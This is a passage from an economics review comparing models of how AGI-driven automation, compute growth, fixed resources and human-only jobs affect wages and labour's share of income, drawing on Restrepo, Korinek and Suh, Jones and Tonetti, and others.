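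|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many disappear quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Output grows by about 2% a year in the first scenario and eventually by 18% a year in the second. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), labour and compute "earn equal returns" after the collapse, so a worker earns the same as a machine that can do the same amount of work.

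Wages collapse before the last task goes, which is surprising if people are the weak link. The reason is that the same number of people have to share fewer and fewer tasks. Korinek and Suh measure capital so that one unit does as much work as one person. People stop being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches

(K/L) / (1 + K/L)

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, that happens when machines can do 10/11 of the tasks, or 91%. People are still the only ones who can do the other 9%, but there are so many of them that some go back to competing with machines. In Korinek and Suh's example with this much capital, total wages fall by about 85% between roughly 83% and 91% automation. The threshold doesn't depend on σ, so even tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another don't protect wages beyond it.

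More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If some tasks always remain for people, wages keep rising as long as machines take over those tasks more slowly than the capital stock can grow in the long run. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, that limit is 18% a year. Below 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster.

In Jones and Tonetti's study, about 1.7% of the remaining tasks were automated each year in the past, far below either limit. Leaving people only 1% of tasks by 2030 would require a rate of more than 34% a year, at which wages in this model would be heading for a collapse. But capital growth of 18% a year is an extreme assumption. If capital could grow by only 5% a year, automation would have to stay below 5% a year for wages to keep rising.

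Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse and Restrepo finds that they rise because they compare full automation with different starting points. Korinek and Suh start with an economy in which machines already do 61% of tasks. Their parameters imply that full automation cuts the wage from 1.4 to 0.5, a fall of 64%. Their formula also gives a wage of 0.5 in an economy with no capital at all. Full automation therefore leaves workers much worse off than they were the year before it began, but no worse off than if machines had never existed, which agrees with Restrepo. As in his model, automating research can make wages rise again by making everything more productive.

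### Will wages fall suddenly?

Restrepo considers two routes to AGI. In one, AI can already do a task, but firms wait to automate it until they have enough compute to make that worthwhile. Total wages rise throughout the transition, though pay in a particular occupation may fall for a while as its workers move to other tasks. In the other, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as someone invents a way to do it. A worker's pay drops suddenly when AI can do every task that the worker can do.

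In the invented economy, the effect on wages depends on whether AI learns to judge before or after compute becomes plentiful. If AI learned to judge when there were only 100 units of compute, wages would not fall, and would rise from 0.5 to 1 as compute grew. If it learned when there were already 40,000 units, output would jump from 2,000 to 10,100, but the wage would drop from 10 to 1. The people whose work is automated last may therefore earn the most beforehand and take the largest pay cut afterward.

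Thompson and colleagues expect a shortage of compute to delay some tasks and a shortage of ability to delay others. Korinek and Suh add that workers differ in the difficulty of the tasks they can do. A shrinking group who can do the hardest tasks could earn more and more, while everyone else earned only what it would cost to have a machine do their work.

The number of jobs may also change. In Restrepo's model, workers always find work, but Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, assume that employers hire a person for a job only while at least one of its tasks requires a human. As automation nears completion in their model, total wages can fall because there are fewer jobs, while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Average pay among people with jobs would then be a misleading measure of how workers were doing.

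### Will there be enough compute?

In Restrepo's model, the labour share cannot exceed people's share of all the computing in the economy, counting brains as computers. He cites estimates that one brain performs about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the lower figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second, about 8,000 times the estimated capacity of the world's AI chips in 2025. The limit therefore hardly constrains the labour share yet.

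| Highest possible labour share | If compute triples every year | If compute grows 22% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 years | 45 years |
| 1% | 12 years | 68 years |

These times count from 2025 and assume that AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work. If it needs less, the times would be shorter. The higher estimate of the brain's computation would add about 4 years to the times in the first column and 23 years to those in the second.

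Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Improvement in ordinary processors slowed from 52% a year in 1994–2003 to 4% a year in 2015–2018, and they expect the specialised chips that run AI to meet the same physical limits. Better algorithms have helped language models more than better chips have, contributing as much between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with a 45-fold gain from hardware efficiency. But algorithms have theoretical limits too, and if both kinds of progress stop, doubling compute will double its cost.

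Cost could keep people in work long after AI can replace them. Thompson and colleagues cite a computer vision analysis that found people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Kording and Marinescu, however, report that the price of a given AI task has been halving about every six months. Much of the cost in the vision study also came from building a separate system for each firm, which general-purpose models may avoid. The study is therefore better evidence that cost can delay automation than that the delay will last decades.

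Someone also has to pay for the compute. Edhan and Hellman point out that investment comes partly from workers' savings, which shrink if automation cuts wages, so rapid automation could undermine its own funding. They define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of machines and AI save enough to fund further automation without workers' savings. Restrepo avoids this problem by assuming that compute grows at a given rate. That assumption is also why growth never explodes in his model, unlike in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, where extra output pays for more machines.

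### Energy and materials

Human work could also stop limiting growth because something else becomes scarcer. Bayesian Investor thinks the bottlenecks after 2030 will mostly be things like energy.

Wages can fall even if there are always tasks that only people can do. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives 10% of income, this happens even in their business-as-usual scenario. The fixed resource slows investment, so automation eventually outpaces it. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. Growth eventually stops too.

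Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy, for example by mastering fusion. Expanding supply seems more plausible for energy than for rare minerals, which Thompson and colleagues mention as a possible limit. If rare minerals do limit growth, people would no longer be the bottleneck, but output wouldn't keep growing with compute either.

### Work that has to be human

Thompson and colleagues' clearest counterexample to Restrepo's first premise is sport. Spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement, which no amount of compute can supply. They add that this need not change his conclusion, because growth can continue as long as AI can do enough tasks to keep output rising, and an economy doesn't need more athletes to produce more food and energy.

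Whether jobs reserved for people limit growth depends on whether they are bottlenecks. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest or judge "nostalgic jobs" because society may choose to keep them human even after machines could do them. In their model every task is essential, so reserving enough jobs keeps labour scarce and wages rising. In the baseline scenario, a government that maximises wages starts to hold automation back in year 14. Wages then grow exponentially, but the economy eventually gives up almost all of its potential output. Restrepo lists judicial work as supplementary rather than a bottleneck, which would mean that keeping human judges barely slows growth or raises wages.

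Restrepo's view seems right for sport. Jones and Tonetti include professional sport among the tasks that people may do for decades, but their production function, taken literally, implies that an economy with no professional athletes would produce nothing. Jones and Tonetti's view is more persuasive for care, because a country that kept getting richer but could not look after more of its old people might well spend a growing share of its income on carers.

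One reason to expect this, from Thompson and colleagues, is that people spend a larger share of their money on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. Restrepo's model rules out this shift by assuming that doubling every kind of work doubles its value to people. If rich people kept spending a fifth of their income on things that only humans could provide, the labour share could never fall much below a fifth, and wages would grow with the economy. The experiments with real money found no premium for human-made stories or games, but nobody has tested what people would buy if they were a hundred times richer.

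### Disagreements about the end and about the date

Jones and Tonetti simulate three paths that hardly differ for 75 years if past patterns continue, but end very differently. In their model, if machines eventually do every task, labour's share of income falls to zero, as in Restrepo's model. If 3% of tasks always need people, labour's share rises to 100%, because everything else becomes so plentiful that nearly all income goes to people who do the scarce tasks. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking without reaching zero, labour keeps about 64% of income.

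Restrepo therefore agrees with Jones and Tonetti about the end state if machines eventually do everything. In that case, whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5, whether AI masters the remaining tasks by 2030, and how quickly compute gets cheaper affect only when the economy reaches that state. Compute costs would change the end state only if they stopped falling while people were still cheaper at some essential task.

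People disagree about whether growth will always need some work that machines can't do at an affordable price. The answer depends partly on technology and partly on what people will want to buy. If people prefer to be cared for by humans, care could become a bottleneck even if a robot could do it perfectly.

New tasks could also keep labour's share up. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new work for people and about 60% if new work fully replaces the work machines take over. But the simulation assumes that people will do the new tasks. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine basic mental operations that people already perform. An AI that could do all of those operations could do the new jobs as soon as they appeared.

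Farboodi and colleagues find that workers can end up worse off when tasks are harder to substitute for one another, even though this protects them at any given moment. If tasks are very hard to substitute, the economy needs plenty of each one, including those that only people can do, and firms use the data from that work to train machines to do it. Eventually every task is automated and wages stop growing. When tasks are easier to substitute, firms may keep using machines for what machines already do well and never collect enough data to automate the rest, so wages can rise without limit. But this requires that data from one task be useless for another. If skills learned in one task help AI with the next, as often happens with today's general-purpose models, every task in the paper's model is eventually automated, however easy tasks are to substitute.
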